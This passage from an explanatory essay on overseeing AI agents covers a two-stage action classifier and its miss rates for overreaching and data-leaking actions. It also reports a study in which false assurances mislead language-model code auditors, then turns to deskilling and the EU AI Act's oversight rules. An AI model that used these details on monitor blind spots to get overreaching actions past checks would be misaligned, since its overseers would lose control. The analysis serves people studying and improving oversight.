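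A fast filter first examines each action and flags anything doubtful. A slower stage, in which the model reasons before deciding, then reconsiders only the flagged actions. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, it must stop and ask the user. Anthropic first published these error rates in March 2026:

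| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed, of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data missed, of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If an agent takes 200 harmless actions a day that need checking, the fast filter alone would wrongly block 17 of them, while the two stages together would block about one but miss more overreaching actions. The second stage makes the classifier more lenient, but the first two rows of the table imply that it also makes the classifier better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, with d′ rising from about 2.9 to 3.6.

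The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. Anthropic calls the result a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully approve every action. In its later experiment, the classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands than people did, which suggests that few users are that careful.

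The classifier judges only the agent's actions, so it can't protect someone who receives bad advice and acts on it themselves. It also runs on one of Anthropic's own models, which may share some blind spots with the agent it checks.

### Do automated reviewers defer too?

Replacing people with a model would achieve little if the model accepted what it reads just as readily. In October 2026, Liu and Gao published a detailed test of this problem in computer security. They took 916 pairs of program functions, each pair made up of a function with a security flaw and its repaired version. Language models judged whether each function was safe, sometimes with notes from a code analyser that Liu and Gao had built.

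Some of the notes were false. A false assurance was a note that the code contained a safety check when it didn't, and a false alarm was a note that an existing check was missing. In both cases, a model could discover the error by reading the function. The researchers compared each false note with true notes about the same operations, so the presence of a note alone couldn't explain the result. They ran 16,572 audits in total, with eleven model configurations from four vendors.

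A model called deepseek-chat detected 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances. False alarms raised its accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. In four of seven models tested later, false assurances significantly reduced detection, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

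The problem was mostly a failure to check. During ordinary audits, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When asked to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the claims in false alarms and 76% of those in false assurances. This resembles a person who could find a mistake but sees no reason to look. Another model, qwen-plus, disputed false assurances somewhat more often than false alarms.

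Liu and Gao then tried several remedies on deepseek-chat. The table shows how each remedy changed the model's detection of flawed functions when the notes contained false assurances.

| Remedy | First test, percentage points | Later test on new functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reword assurances as claims to verify | +18 | +8 (not significant) |
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | +11 (not significant) | not tested |
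| Print the line of code that each note cites | no effect | not tested |
| Remove all assurances | no effect | not tested |
| Judge the code before seeing the notes | +5 | not tested |
| Check each claim separately and remove refuted ones | +6 | not tested |
| Check each claim separately and show which ones the code contradicts | +13 | +12 |

The first row shows that a remedy that looks good in one experiment may not work as well in another. Rewording the assurances produced the largest gain, but most of it disappeared on new functions. Separate checking held up much better for deepseek-chat, although it doubled the number of model runs. For qwen-plus, the gain was only six points and not significant.

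Printing the relevant code didn't help, even when it contradicted the note beside it. This counts against designs that only show a reviewer independent evidence. The reviewer may also need to be asked specifically to compare the code with the note, though people might notice a contradiction that a model overlooks.

Removing all the assurances didn't help either, and it reduced detection by ten points when the notes were true. Anthropic's classifier, by contrast, did better without the agent's prose. The results may differ because a reader can usually tell what a command will do, whereas a missing safety check is hard to spot without a hint about where to look. Builders of automated reviewers would have to test which information helps for their own task. The code auditors weren't supervising agents, and real analysers make different mistakes from those Liu and Gao planted, so the size of the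 effect may not carry over.

### What people lose when they review less

Reviewers need practice to stay good at finding errors. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. They also describe a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools rated their own critical thinking lower, but people who think less critically may use AI more. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 people. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that they worried about losing skills, but worry is weaker evidence than a measured decline.

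The supply of future reviewers could also shrink. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that junior employees' share of Anthropic's technical departments has fallen from 21% in early 2025 to 14%. Hochstein points out that senior engineers start as junior ones, so an industry that stops hiring beginners will eventually run out of experts. People who do a sample of tasks without the agent would keep some of their skill, and their work could provide the independent judgements described above.

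Accountability also becomes harder to assign. A person who never examined an action can't explain why it was reasonable, and a person who clicked through hundreds of prompts may not do much better. If a classifier makes the decision, someone in the organisation has to answer for its rules and its error rate. Wilmers and colleagues found that employees were already moving towards this kind of work, by monitoring groups of agents and building tools that show what the agents are doing.

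### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias in Article 14, which covers high-risk systems, including some AI used in education, asylum decisions and criminal proceedings. It would not usually cover an ordinary travel or coding assistant. The text, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page as of 27 July 2026, requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it.

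For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, the law requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. It allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where this would be disproportionate.

These duties don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as education and asylum, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. EU lawmakers postponed the rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

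Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act gives the duty to address automation bias to the wrong party. Providers must make awareness of the bias possible, but the organisation that uses the system sets the workload, incentives and training that also affect it. That organisation must assign competent overseers but has no matching duty concerning the bias. Enforcement would also be difficult, because proving over-reliance usually requires knowing the right decision, and many of these decisions have no clear right answer. They propose that the technical standards refer to current research on automation bias.

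The experimental evidence supports their doubts about awareness. The students in Skitka's experiment knew that their aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong directives. Article 14 also requires effective oversight, which demands more than awareness. A standard could make that requirement concrete by requiring tests with planted errors. A provider that only added a notice about automation bias would have little evidence that the notice worked.

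### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are generally unable to do the job the policies give them. He argues that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can justify using a doubtful algorithm by promising that a person will check it. If the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

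Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the proposal. This process would be slow, and it suits government programmes better than the thousands of small decisions that a company's agents make each day.

The main reply is that some decisions need a person even if people are poor at catching errors. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the AI Act doesn't specify which kinds or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable, so someone has to make that judgement. A more accurate model can't settle it, because people disagree about what the right outcome is. Someone also has to be responsible for the decision, explain it to the person affected and change it if the explanation is inadequate.

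Both positions can be right because they concern different jobs. People can decide what an agent is for, what it may never do and which mistakes are tolerable without also being the last defence against a dangerous command. But Anthropic's trial with professional analysts showed that value judgements are open to influence too, so people making them need to see the alternatives before the agent recommends one.

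Green's demand for evidence applies well beyond government. Human approval worked far better in Yan's experiment than in Anthropic's, so the presence of a human reviewer is very weak evidence that a system is well protected. An organisation that relies on reviewers to prevent harm should measure how often they succeed.
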